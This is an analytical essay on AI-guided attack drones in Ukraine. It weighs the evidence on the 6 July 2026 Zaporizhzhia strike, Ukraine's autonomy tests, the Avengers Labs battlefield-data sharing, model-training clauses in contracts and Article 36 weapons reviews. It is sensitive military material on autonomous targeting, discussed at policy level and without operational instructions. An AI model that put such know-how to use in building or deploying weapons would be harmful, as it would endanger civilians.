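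By September 2026, successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The ministry gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. The rise also doesn't show that accuracy improved, since ten times as many flights with the same hit rate would produce it. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) gives official figures of more than 70 AI systems in use for striking targets and more than 200 companies making AI drones. These figures don't show how many units are in use, since a product may have sold ten or ten thousand. VTC News reports that fully piloted drones remain the majority and cause most casualties.

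The ministry also described a test it had run with Brave1, a defence innovation cluster. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle in two of three attempts. Six passed and received recommendations for procurement.

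With only three attempts, a module that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time would pass about 78% of the time. The published criteria also cover only hits on the intended vehicle and do not test whether the drone leaves a civilian car alone.

It is also unclear whether the pilot or the drone chose the target in this test. If the pilot marked the vehicle on a screen before handing over control, the companies demonstrated terminal guidance, but if the drone found the vehicle by itself, they demonstrated most of what a searching weapon needs. The ministry's assurance about human control doesn't settle this. In the English text, the ministry says that a human "still makes the decision to carry out a strike", but in the Ukrainian statement that LB.ua quotes, the human decides on "use", which could mean use of force or use of the AI. RBC-Ukraine's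 *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* (2026) reports that soldiers will decide when to use the function on a given mission, which they could do even if the weapon then picks its own target.

Ground robots are further behind. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation for them. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (December 2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer Tencore had tested an AI navigation system on a ground vehicle in combat. The test covered navigation and did not change who chooses the target, though the headline calls it the world's first AI-controlled mission by such a vehicle.

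### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The station is 14 km from the front line. One drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck its wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

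Seven weeks later, on 24 August, the New York Times published Kramer's investigation. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this and other attacks told him that no human pilot had guided the drone. They said operators had programmed it to fly to that petrol station, and that near the station its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Their evidence varies a good deal in strength.

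The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of them was transmitting radio signals, so it is very unlikely that someone was piloting them by radio. This alone does not show that the software chose a target, since the drones could have been following a preset route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out.

Investigators also found onboard Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, consumer computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Times reporters photographed the modules in two recovered drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were, which is solid evidence about the hardware. But the Ukrainians also found terrain images on the module from the attack. The drone could use these to stay on course, so the computer would have had a purpose even if the drone didn't select its own target.

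The recovered code is the most important evidence. Ukrainian officials said that the module was unencrypted and that experts could tell from its code which types of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If so, the software could select a target. However, outsiders have only the account of these officials, whose country is at war with the drone's makers.

Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Reporters examined two other drones, which had failed to explode. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the strike "would be" the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians, but some later reports dropped her conditional.

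According to the Ukrainian outlet IRTAFAX, Reuters said it could not independently verify the reports that Russia had used fully autonomous drones. Reuters was covering a 7 September speech in which Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said he was "horrified" by the reports and called for an urgent ban. His speech does not separately confirm them. *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as placing the deaths in "last month", which matches the date of the Times article, not the date of the strike.

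It seems very likely that the drone flew without a pilot and fairly likely that it carried software for recognising targets. It is much less certain whether that software had already picked out a tank when the drone hit the wall.

Even if every detail is right, the first of the four questions has no clear answer, because people chose the petrol station. Someone could argue that the station was the target and the software picked only the point of impact, which would make the drone a more accurate version of a weapon flying to coordinates. That depends on whether the drone would have attacked a propane tank if it had detected one in a yard two streets away. If so, the software was choosing among targets, but if its instructions confined it to the station, the operators had left it much less to decide than the phrase "guided entirely by AI" suggests.

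The deaths are also little evidence of how well software selects targets, because the drone killed people by flying into a building on the way, which a piloted drone can do too.

### Conversion, or a weapon built without an operator?

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the Molniya was already in mass production when Russia began AI-guided test flights with it in May 2026, after months of trials with another drone, the V2U. Russia therefore adapted an existing design. Whether this counts as conversion depends on what guided the earlier version. Kramer says that earlier drones generally either had a pilot, who used radio or a fibre-optic cable, or flew to programmed coordinates. The design was converted if the computer took over a pilot's task, but if it replaced programmed coordinates, the weapon became more autonomous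 without taking over a task from a person.

The individual drone had no antenna when it was launched, so it could not receive commands from a pilot by radio, and nobody has reported that it ever had an antenna. The most defensible description is that Russia converted a product line, but this particular drone probably never had an operator. A rule that applies only when an owner modifies a piloted machine would miss a drone that leaves the factory already converted.

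There is no sign that the software learned from pilots' recordings either. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon as "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he is right, controls on operational data would not have prevented its development.

### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has reportedly gone as far, perhaps earlier. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a one-off battlefield test two years before. He was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London (*Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026).

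*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Gerald Mako, Small Wars Journal, 2026) gives more detail. Ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked with no human input into the final decision, in a setting called "Terminator mode". By the four questions, this would be a clear case of a searching weapon, clearer than Zaporizhzhia, where a petrol station narrowed the search. But the evidence is weaker, because it comes from one manufacturer with a commercial interest in the claim, the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and nobody has made wreckage or code public.

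A second account comes from a source better placed to know about the tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* reports him as saying that it attacked fuel storage and military equipment and killed no civilians. His claim about civilians is harder to accept without question, because the strikes took place in territory that Ukraine does not control.

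These accounts are hard to reconcile with the official position. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception, but the ministry's September test was of software that controls that stage. He may have meant a ban on letting software choose the target, which would be more consistent with the ministry's assurance. The Crimean tests, as Fedorov described them, would breach such a ban.

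### The arguments for and against going further

The military case for terminal guidance is strong because the technology defeats jamming near the target and requires less operator skill, while a person still picks the target. Civilians may also benefit if an army sends two drones instead of nine and fewer of them crash at random.

The next step, letting the software pick the target, is useful in fewer situations than its supporters tend to suggest. A drone that flies to coordinates already has no pilot to expose and no link to jam. Letting it choose its own target helps mainly when the target moves or its exact location is unknown, which is also when the operator knows least about what the drone will find. Against a fixed target such as a petrol station, it helps by making the point of impact more accurate.

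Claims about precision need a similar check. Kramer writes that self-targeting drones can be more accurate than munitions programmed with coordinates. Some experts argue that weapons should be required to have AI, because a bomb or shell cannot detect what it will hit. This argument is reasonable when the alternative is artillery, but much weaker when it is a pilot watching live video. The CSIS success rates don't show whether autonomous drones are more precise than piloted ones, since a jammed drone that crashes in a field presumably counts as a failure, and much of the improvement may come from more drones reaching the target area. CSIS describes the precision as not very high, with users content if a drone strikes within a "reasonable radius".

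Precision also differs from distinction, the legal duty to tell civilians from military targets, because a drone can hit exactly what its software selected even when the software selected the wrong target. IRTAFAX asks whether a machine could detect that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. Software trained to find propane tanks could not do this unless someone had also trained it to recognise people and what they were doing.

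In 2014 David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants or show the proportionality that the law requires. He has since changed his mind, he told the Guardian in an interview relayed by the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg. He argues that the pace of modern war will leave no time for a person to approve each action, and that generative AI now makes it possible to build the military's existing ethics into the machine. He proposes dividing a drone's actions into six variables. Before each mission, a human would set the weight of each variable and limits on factors such as the expected share of civilians near the target. He thinks the results could be ethically better than human decisions.

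Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called this position absurd and dangerous, arguing that AI only processes data and cannot make judgements. That reply is too sweeping to persuade anyone who expects the software to improve. A more practical objection is that a limit on civilians works only if the drone can detect them, including those under a roof. The expected share is also a forecast made before launch. Omand bases his argument on the progress of generative AI and the speed of war, but a field trial would be better evidence. He has also held senior posts in defence companies and advises an investment firm.

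Omand's argument is narrower than it first appears, because he still wants a human "on the loop" who supervises the system without approving each action. That supervisor needs a communications link, but the main reason for removing the operator is that the link can be jammed. Once it fails, only the settings chosen before launch remain. Omand counts those as moral control, and British policy allows setting a system's operating limits to count as human involvement. Whether this is enough probably depends on the size of the operating area and the length of the flight.

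Predictability is a separate worry, because engineers do not write a trained model's rules themselves and nobody can fully foresee what it will do in a new scene. The enemy has good reason to create new scenes. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The Los Angeles Times article *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* reports that in August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The Zaporizhzhia drone killed three people, but if it was targeting propane tanks, a ban only on targeting people would not have covered it.

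A small program that looks for one kind of object in one small area is fairly predictable, but it does not account for people nearby. To weigh civilian harm as Omand proposes, a program would have to interpret far more of the scene, and its behaviour would be harder to test in advance.

Mako also objects that it becomes harder to hold anyone accountable. This is a real problem after any conversion, but people still make some of the decisions. Whoever sent the drone to a petrol station in a city can be asked to justify that choice, whatever the software did next.

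Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at Cal Poly who studies automated war, told the Los Angeles Times that countries find it much harder to give up a weapon once it has shown an advantage in battle. He thinks those who want a ban have "basically lost that race". In November 2026, Euronews' *Rusya BM'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için müzakereyi engelliyor* reported that Russia was blocking treaty negotiations. Even without a treaty, a commander must be able to show who chose a target. Mako warns that a weapon with no data link may leave no operator logs or video. In Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainians could read the code only because the module was unencrypted, and CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its own drone software.

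## Deciding who may use operational data, and for what

The recordings that could show an investigator who chose a target can also train software to choose targets. Whether anyone may use them that way depends largely on contracts and licences, and the people who signed those for a piloted system may never have thought about training. A buyer, or an auditor who arrives later, can work through five questions:

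1. Who owns the recordings?
2. Who may copy them?
3. Who may train models on them?
4. Who owns the trained models?
5. What happens when recordings or models reach someone outside the contract?

Permission to use operational data for one purpose doesn't determine whether it may be used for another, or who owns what is made from it. A repair company may need to copy a flight log to find a fault, but that gives it no obvious right to train a model on the log. Likewise, the owner of the recordings doesn't automatically own a model that another company trained on them with its own code and computers.

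It can be hard to determine who may use operational data, because many legal systems do not treat data as property in the way they treat a drone. One party may hold copyright in the video, while another has a contractual right to keep it confidential and a third runs the server with the only full copy. If the contract doesn't cover who may use the data, the company that runs the server will probably decide.

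### How a contract for a piloted system leaves training open

Suppose the company that inspects steel storage tanks bought its piloted drones under a contract whose only data terms are that the company owns all images and the supplier may use operating data "to maintain and improve its products". When they signed it, both sides were thinking of problems such as an overheating motor.

Two years later, the supplier trains software on the inspectors' flights and the cracks they marked, then sells it to a rival inspection firm. The supplier can argue that it improved a product, while the customer can argue that it never agreed to give a competitor its inspectors' skill. Both arguments are reasonable. Owning the images may not help the customer much, because the rival never receives them.

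The contract also does not make clear whether "operating data" includes the inspectors' steering commands. Engineers would want those commands to diagnose faults or to train a program to copy the inspectors. The contract does not distinguish between these two uses, because the parties assumed when they wrote it that a person would always fly the drone.

### Why deleting the data is not enough

If the customer complains, the supplier could delete every recording and still sell the software, because deleting the recordings does not change a model already trained on them.

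Retraining from scratch without the withdrawn recordings reliably removes their influence, but it takes about as much computation as the original training. To reduce the amount of retraining, engineers can divide the recordings among, say, ten smaller models and combine their outputs. Withdrawing one recording then requires retraining only one of the ten, although the combination may be less accurate than a single model trained on everything. Researchers have also developed "unlearning" methods, which try to remove the influence of particular examples from a finished model. These methods take less computation than retraining, but it is difficult to verify that they worked.

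All of these remedies require a record of which recordings went into which model. The supplier also has to reach every copy of the software, including copies on drones that never connect to a network. It may also have used the first model's outputs to train a second one without using the recordings themselves. A buyer who cares about how the recordings are used for training therefore has to settle the terms before training starts.

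### Ukraine opens its battlefield recordings

Ukraine has had to answer these questions for combat footage on a large scale. On 12 March 2026 its cabinet adopted Resolution No. 310, which lets Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train models on battlefield data. Fedorov, then defence minister, said the task was to make drones and other combat systems more autonomous (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*). He called the arrangement "win-win", because partners would get data from a modern war and Ukraine would get new technology sooner. Allies and companies had been asking for access, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).

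The platform for this training, Avengers Labs, is built around five million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield management system. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets among the contents. It also describes two common uses for the resulting models: terminal guidance, and missions in which a drone enters a designated area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic".

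A drone sent to search an area could be a weapon that chooses its own targets, depending on what its mission logic allows. The same detection model could be used whether or not the drone chooses its own targets, so a licence that permits training "for target recognition" would not restrict a company to either use.

Britain and Ukraine signed an AI partnership on 24 August 2026. According to the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, Britain will be the first international partner with access to Avengers Labs. That claim needs some qualification, because Ukraine had announced a similar partnership with Germany in April (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The two can be reconciled if, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, Ukraine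 had shared combat data with allies before but had not let a foreign country use the training platform itself.

LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026), citing the Ukrainian ministry, reports the practical terms that followed on 25 September. Britain's defence ministry will choose up to 12 companies by competition. The companies must pass Ukrainian export-control procedures before they start. They may train and test models inside the platform but cannot directly access or download the dataset. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay. The first competition is for models that help drones work when contact with their operators or satellite navigation is limited, and drone swarms are a priority.

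### What the protected environment controls

In a protected environment of this kind, the company brings its model to the host's systems and trains it there, so it can improve the model without taking a copy of the frames. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary of the resolution by the law firm Asters, confirms that the rules forbid any direct access that would allow extraction, copying or transfer.

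Letting companies use the frames without downloading them is a safeguard, because a company that held copies could pass them to anyone, and an enemy who obtained them could learn what Ukrainian cameras detect well and badly. The host can also end a company's access, which is much harder once the company has downloaded the data.

The protection isn't perfect even against copying, because models can memorise some of their training examples. But a model's size limits how much it can store. At an assumed 200 kilobytes per frame, five million frames take up about a terabyte. A 100-megabyte model, small enough for a cheap onboard computer, could hold only about 500 such frames even if it stored nothing else. A host worried about bulk theft can therefore check the size of the files being taken out.

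Restrictions on copying frames do not limit how a trained model is used. More than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models on the platform, and three products made with it are in combat use, according to LB.ua. The trained models, or something made from them, must therefore be leaving the platform. A model that has left is an ordinary file, which its holder could install on a different drone, train further on other data, or connect to software that attacks without an operator's approval.

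A host could keep control of the model by never releasing it and having drones send it their video for analysis. However, the British competition calls for models that work when communications are poor, so they will presumably have to run on the drone. A drone that has lost contact with its operator also can't check whether its licence is still valid.

The host could still keep a copy of each model that leaves, record which data trained it, and require the company to register each product that uses it. If investigators later found a model in an unapproved weapon, they could compare it with the stored copy. A ban on downloads does not impose these measures by itself, so the licence has to require them.

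The environment also provides no way to retrieve data that left earlier. In June 2025 the UK Government announced a separate agreement to feed technology data sets from Ukraine's front line into British production lines. If British firms received files under that agreement, their obligations depend on its terms, not on Avengers Labs' current rules.

### What the published terms leave open

The resolution requires every access agreement to cover where and for how long the data may be used, payment, confidentiality, monitoring, liability, disputes and subcontractors. The permission must be non-exclusive, and it is free for Ukrainian companies. The monitoring and liability terms are especially useful because the ministry can enforce them.

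Asters' list of these required terms, which isn't exhaustive, doesn't mention who owns a trained model or what its owner may do with it after the agreement ends. The term on territory may not settle this either, because "use in the United Kingdom" could mean that the training must happen there or that the finished drone must stay there.

Other Ukrainian rules may fill part of the gap. The resolution classes AI models developed in the project as military-purpose goods, which makes them subject to export controls. Under a policy the government approved in April 2026, parties should document who owns the results of defence development, who may use them and how they may be transferred. The policy applies to technology that the state created or paid for, so it may not cover a model that a British company trains with its own money.

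In the UK Government's August *Joint Declaration of Intent*, the two countries promise to respect each other's sovereignty over data and to extend the partnership's outputs to trusted allies "by mutual agreement". If that phrase covers trained models, Ukraine could veto their transfer to a third country. But the declaration creates no legal obligations and is between governments, so a company's duties would have to come from its own contract.

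It is also unclear whether the companies must give Ukraine's forces a licence to use what they build. Ukraine clearly expects to benefit from faster progress, but that expectation does not give it a right to any particular model. Without that right, Ukraine might supply the data for a British product and then have to buy the product at full price. It is also unclear from the announcements how long companies may keep their models, or whether a company sold to a foreign owner may take its models with it.

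Three companies, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, were already taking part in the British pilot projects by August, a month before the competition for up to 12 places. One project turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that detects intruders. The British government says the project uses Ukrainian data, but it is not obvious how pictures of tanks would help. Qubit's *Ukrán háborús adatokat vásárol a brit védelmi minisztérium* (2026) reports that Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that the Ukrainian data helps with these sensors, though he expects it to be useful elsewhere. Either the project uses a different kind of data from the annotated frames, or the data matters less than the announcement implies. A reviewer would need to know which is true, and under what terms the companies received the data.

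Rules on operational data also need to account for the host's own suppliers. Ukraine has a second protected environment, Brave1 Dataroom, which began with images of aerial targets such as Shahed drones. It runs on software from the US company Palantir, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using it by June. Palantir's role does not show that it can see or use the data, but it does mean that rules for the companies doing the training are incomplete unless the contract with the platform's supplier has matching ones.

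### Two private cases

Enabled Intelligence, a US firm that labels data for AI, has reportedly used 500,000 hours of drone footage. Converting those hours to frames, which would give 54 billion at 30 frames a second, does not allow a fair comparison with Avengers Labs' five million frames, because annotators usually label only a small selection from a much longer recording.

Annotators have to look at the pictures to label them, so their contract can't ban direct access. It has to control copying in some other way, such as by making them work on the owner's computers. The labels are also valuable in themselves, and a contract that returns the footage to its owner but doesn't mention the labels could leave the annotation company with a useful asset. None of the five questions about ownership and use can be answered from the reported number of hours.

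Foundation, a US robotics company, has put its Phantom humanoid robots through a trial in Ukraine. The fact that a trial took place doesn't establish who kept the recordings or whether Foundation may train on them. Rights to the recordings may be the most valuable part of the deal for a company with a new robot, because it has few other ways to learn how the robot fails in a war. A humanoid working next to soldiers would also record them at close range.

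Ukraine adopted separate rules in April 2026 for buying new products and testing them in combat. The rules allow test reports to include video, audio and log files, and Asters' account of them mentions no restriction on using that material for training. An army that wants to test a robot without helping to train software to replace its operator should therefore write the restriction into the trial agreement.

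### People in the recordings

In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément argue that the rules for responsible military AI should include data governance. They look to civil practice for lessons but recognise that some of it will not apply to armed forces. Their concerns include biased datasets, the shortage of data that fits military conditions, and poisoning, in which an adversary plants misleading examples.

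On a shared platform, their approach would mean recording where each frame came from, who labelled it and which models used it. This record would help engineers trace a poisoned batch and data owners enforce their licences. Consent is one civil practice that transfers badly to warfare, because operators cannot obtain it from the enemy infantry they film.

Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, has raised concerns about people whom military systems record. Ukraine's published safeguards are aimed mainly at protecting its soldiers. The ministry says it anonymises and delays the data to avoid additional risks to them. A delay protects soldiers because they will have moved on by the time anyone sees the frame, but it does much less for a family whose house is still there. Removing names and coordinates may not hide the house either, if its roof and the surrounding street are recognisable.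 It is unclear what the ministry removes when it anonymises a frame.

Data collected for one purpose can also be used for others. Janes reported in August that Britain was considering the Ukrainian data for "decision support and target identification functions", which is close to the purpose for which Ukraine collected it. The fibre-optic project is further from that purpose. The British government says the project will protect bases from "protestors" as well as hostile actors, and that airports, prisons and railways could use it later. Qubit reports that Sintela, which makes the sensors, began building a surveillance system on the US-Mexico border in 2020.

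If Murdoch is right that the Ukrainian data adds little to these sensors, its use here may do little harm to the people recorded in Ukraine. But the project shows how quickly an agreement about a war can produce a tool for watching civilians at home. People who accept that drones must film a battlefield to defend a country have not necessarily agreed to that kind of surveillance.

### The case for sharing

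There are still good reasons to share the data. A company without battlefield data will test its software on clean images from a training ground and discover its mistakes only after selling it. The Ukrainian ministry says that private companies could hardly build a comparable dataset. This is credible, because smoke, camouflage, damaged vehicles and cheap cameras are difficult to stage in large numbers.

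The ministry also says that its own detection system, trained on the Avengers data, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. If so, the system helps analysts who could not watch all that video themselves. The 70% figure is hard to interpret because it depends on how the ministry counted the targets that the software missed. It also leaves out false alarms, so a system could find 70% of the tanks and still mark many tractors as tanks.

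Fewer recognition errors would protect civilians as well as soldiers, but only if the software learns to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. All the categories that the ministry lists are military. The software also needs labelled examples of ambulances, buses and farm machinery, and a host that included them would have a much stronger humanitarian argument for sharing the data. However, if dozens of companies train on the same frames, their products may all overlook the same things, and buying a second brand would provide less of a check than the buyer expects.

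The most persuasive argument for sharing operational data is that it helps an ally defend itself. Ukraine is fighting an invasion and needs better drones quickly, and British engineers can help. Refusing to share would do definite harm to prevent a misuse that may never happen. This strongly supports giving a selected ally access for a stated purpose. It does not justify unlimited rights over the trained models, because Ukraine's defence doesn't depend on a British company being free to sell them to anyone.

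Companies should be given access to operational data on easier terms for testing than for training. The data's host can run a company's finished model on frames it has withheld and return only the scores. The company then learns how often its software fails without obtaining a model trained on the data. The Ukrainian resolution lists training, configuration, testing and quality assessment as possible uses, so licences could allow many companies to use the data for testing and quality assessment, but only a few to use it for training and configuration. The host would have to limit repeated attempts, since a company that adjusts its model after every score is gradually fitting it to the test data.

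### Clauses a buyer would need

A buyer of a piloted system can prevent most of these disputes with a page of contract terms. The wording below is a starting point for a lawyer, and the time periods are examples.

| Subject | Possible wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The supplier may not use recordings, operator commands, annotations or outcomes to train or adjust any model, except for the functions named in Annex A. | A right to "improve products" that grows to cover replacing the operator |
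| Retention | The supplier must delete its copies after 90 days and keep a list of every model trained on them. | Old recordings that become training data years later |
| Onward transfer | The supplier may not give recordings, or models trained on them, to anyone else without the buyer's written consent. This includes subcontractors and any new owner of the supplier. | A model that reaches a competitor or another army although no recording does |
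| Notice | The supplier must give 60 days' notice before it trains a model to do an operator's task, and again before it installs one. | A buyer who finds out about a conversion from an update |

Annex A should name functions as narrowly as the machine's designers do. "Keep the aircraft level in wind" is a usable entry, whereas "flight assistance" could eventually cover the whole flight. For a weapon, the annex should list choosing a target separately from steering towards a target that a person chose.

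The retention clause binds the supplier, and the buyer should keep its own copy of anything an investigator might need. Otherwise, deleting the data to prevent training would also destroy the evidence of who chose a target. The buyer should allow its copy to be used only for investigations and audits, or its own staff may start training models on it.

The contract must also specify who owns any permitted model, and whether the buyer may keep using it if the supplier closes. The clause on breaches should require the supplier to stop using the model, replace it with a version from before the breach and pay for retraining without the disputed data, because a promise to delete the recordings is too weak. The buyer needs access to the list of models to enforce this.

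A defence ministry that buys five thousand drones should be able to insist on all of this, but a company that buys five may have too little bargaining power. The small buyer should at least insist on notice of training. Giving notice is little trouble for an honest supplier, and without it the buyer may not learn about the training until the new software is already in use on drones.

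## Deciding whether a converted weapon needs a new legal review

States use legal reviews to assess whether a weapon is lawful. Most must do so under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article was written with new weapons in mind, but a converted drone may look exactly like the one that lawyers already approved, so it can be unclear whether it counts as new.

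### What Article 36 requires

The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A review can therefore end in conditional approval. For example, a lawyer may find a weapon lawful against warships in open water but unlawful in a fishing port, and the navy can then adopt it with that restriction.

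Weapons and means of warfare are equipment, while methods are ways of using that equipment. The difference matters because an army can make a drone autonomous just by removing an approval step. The ICRC's 2006 *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* treats doctrine, rules of engagement and operating procedures as part of how a weapon is used. On that reading, a new procedure for an existing drone can require a legal review.

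A weapon is "new" if it is new to the state, even if it is second-hand. The ICRC guide also covers an existing weapon if a modification alters its function, and any weapon modified since its last review. Taken literally, that last category would include a weapon that had only been repainted. The ICRC's more recent position, that a modification needs review if it changes the weapon's function or effects, is easier to apply.

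More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye have not. The ICRC argues that every state should review its weapons, whether or not it has joined, because it cannot meet its other legal obligations without knowing what those weapons do. The US reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and a 2011 Air Force instruction, since replaced, extended those reviews to weapons that the service modified.

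Article 36 doesn't define "new" or set a review procedure, so each state decides both for itself. States don't have to publish their findings, and manufacturers have no duties under the article. If a company sends an update to a foreign army's drones, the buyer's government has to recognize that the update calls for a review and do its own, whatever the seller's government concluded.

### Three changes to one drone

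Suppose an army's lawyers approved a small armed drone on the basis that its pilot watches live video until impact. The army now wants to improve the drone's navigation, add terminal guidance or let software select targets.

Better navigation, such as software that keeps the drone on course without satellite signals, is probably not a new weapon, means or method. The pilot still finds the target and can break off the attack, and the warhead has the same effects. But if the army uses the software to send drones where the pilot has no video, they would strike coordinates that someone chose earlier. That is a new method of using them, even though a person chose the target. A lawyer should therefore ask how the army plans to use the software, since the technical description may be the same in both cases.

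Terminal guidance is a harder case. Armies have used homing missiles for decades, and neither the US nor the ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous merely because it steers itself to a target that a person picked, which is a reasonable argument against a full review. But Article 57 of the same protocol requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The pilot could do this until impact, as long as the radio link held. With terminal guidance, the army will send the drone where the link is likely to fail, and nobody can call off the attack after lock-on.

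The original approval relied on a safeguard that the modified drone often lacks, so the army should review the drone again as a modified means of warfare. The army will probably approve it, since many lawful weapons work this way. The review is still worth doing because it can set conditions, such as a maximum lock-on distance near houses and a requirement that the drone abandon the attack if it loses its target.

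Adding software that selects targets requires a new review on almost any reading of Article 36. The article concerns how a weapon is used, and although the airframe and warhead are the same, the drone will now attack things that no person picked out. The reviewer has to examine questions that did not arise with a pilot, such as how often the software mistakes a tractor for a military truck and how much a commander must know about an area before sending the drone there. If the software was already installed and the army merely stops requiring a pilot's approval, the method is still new even though the equipment hasn't changed.

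### Many small updates

Suppliers usually deliver software in small releases, each of which may seem too minor to need a legal review. Suppose each release extends the drone's lock-on distance by 10%. Twenty releases would increase it from 300 metres to about 2 km (1.1^20 ≈ 6.7). At the 20 metres a second assumed earlier, they would together add about 85 seconds to the flight after lock-on, although no single release would add more than about nine.

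A reviewer who compares each release only with the one before it will never find a large change. She should compare each release with the last version that lawyers reviewed. If a 50% increase since that version required a new review, the fifth release would trigger one.

The choice of target can pass to the software just as gradually. A supplier might deliver these five releases over two years:

1. The software outlines vehicles in the pilot's video.
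2. It ranks them by likely military value.
3. It aims at the top-ranked vehicle and asks the pilot to confirm.
4. If the pilot doesn't answer within ten seconds, it treats the target as confirmed.
5. If the link fails, it treats the pilot as not having answered.

The fourth release makes this an autonomous weapon, although it may change only a line or two of code. The fifth could appear in the release notes as a fix for dropped connections, but it allows an enemy with a jammer to remove the pilot's veto. Even the third deserves attention, because a tired pilot may confirm whatever the software suggests. The amount of code changed is a poor guide to whether a review is necessary. Some releases change no code, since engineers can retrain a model on new pictures and install it in the same program.

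Testing each release against its predecessor is also an inefficient way to find gradual deterioration. Suppose the software selects a wrong target in 2% of trials and an update raises this to 3%. Testers would need about 3,800 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If ten such updates raise the rate to 12%, about 100 trials each of the newest version and the original would be enough. Testers can run thousands of trials on recorded video, but that many test flights for every update would be impractical.

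Reviewing every software update in full is unrealistic. If each of Ukraine's 70 or more AI strike systems had one update a month, the country's lawyers would face at least 840 reviews a year. A short screening form could deal with most of them. The supplier would have to state whether the update changes who or what chooses the target, the kinds of object the software can attack, where and for how long it may operate, what it does when the link fails, or whether someone can still cancel an attack. A lawyer would review any update that changes one of these.

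Lawyers could also approve limits in advance, such as any lock-on distance up to 500 metres, and let engineers make changes within them without a new review. Both ideas rely on engineers to judge which changes need review, and engineers under pressure to deliver have a reason to call a change minor. Someone outside the project should therefore check a sample of the releases that engineers did not send to the lawyers.

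### The American directive

The United States isn't bound by Article 36, but its Department of Defense has published more detailed rules on autonomy than most states that are bound by it. They are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and replaced on 25 January 2023. The 2023 definitions were evidently still current in July 2026, when Just Security published an argument against overhauling them. That argument is a sign that others want them changed, so anyone applying the directive should check for a newer version.

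The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets without further operator input, but a semi-autonomous weapon by its makers' intent, as one "intended to only engage" targets or specific target groups that an operator selected. A drone that can switch to another truck after losing the one its operator chose could meet both definitions. The directive makes the distinction more open to dispute by classifying some homing weapons that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it likely that they will hit only what the operator selected.

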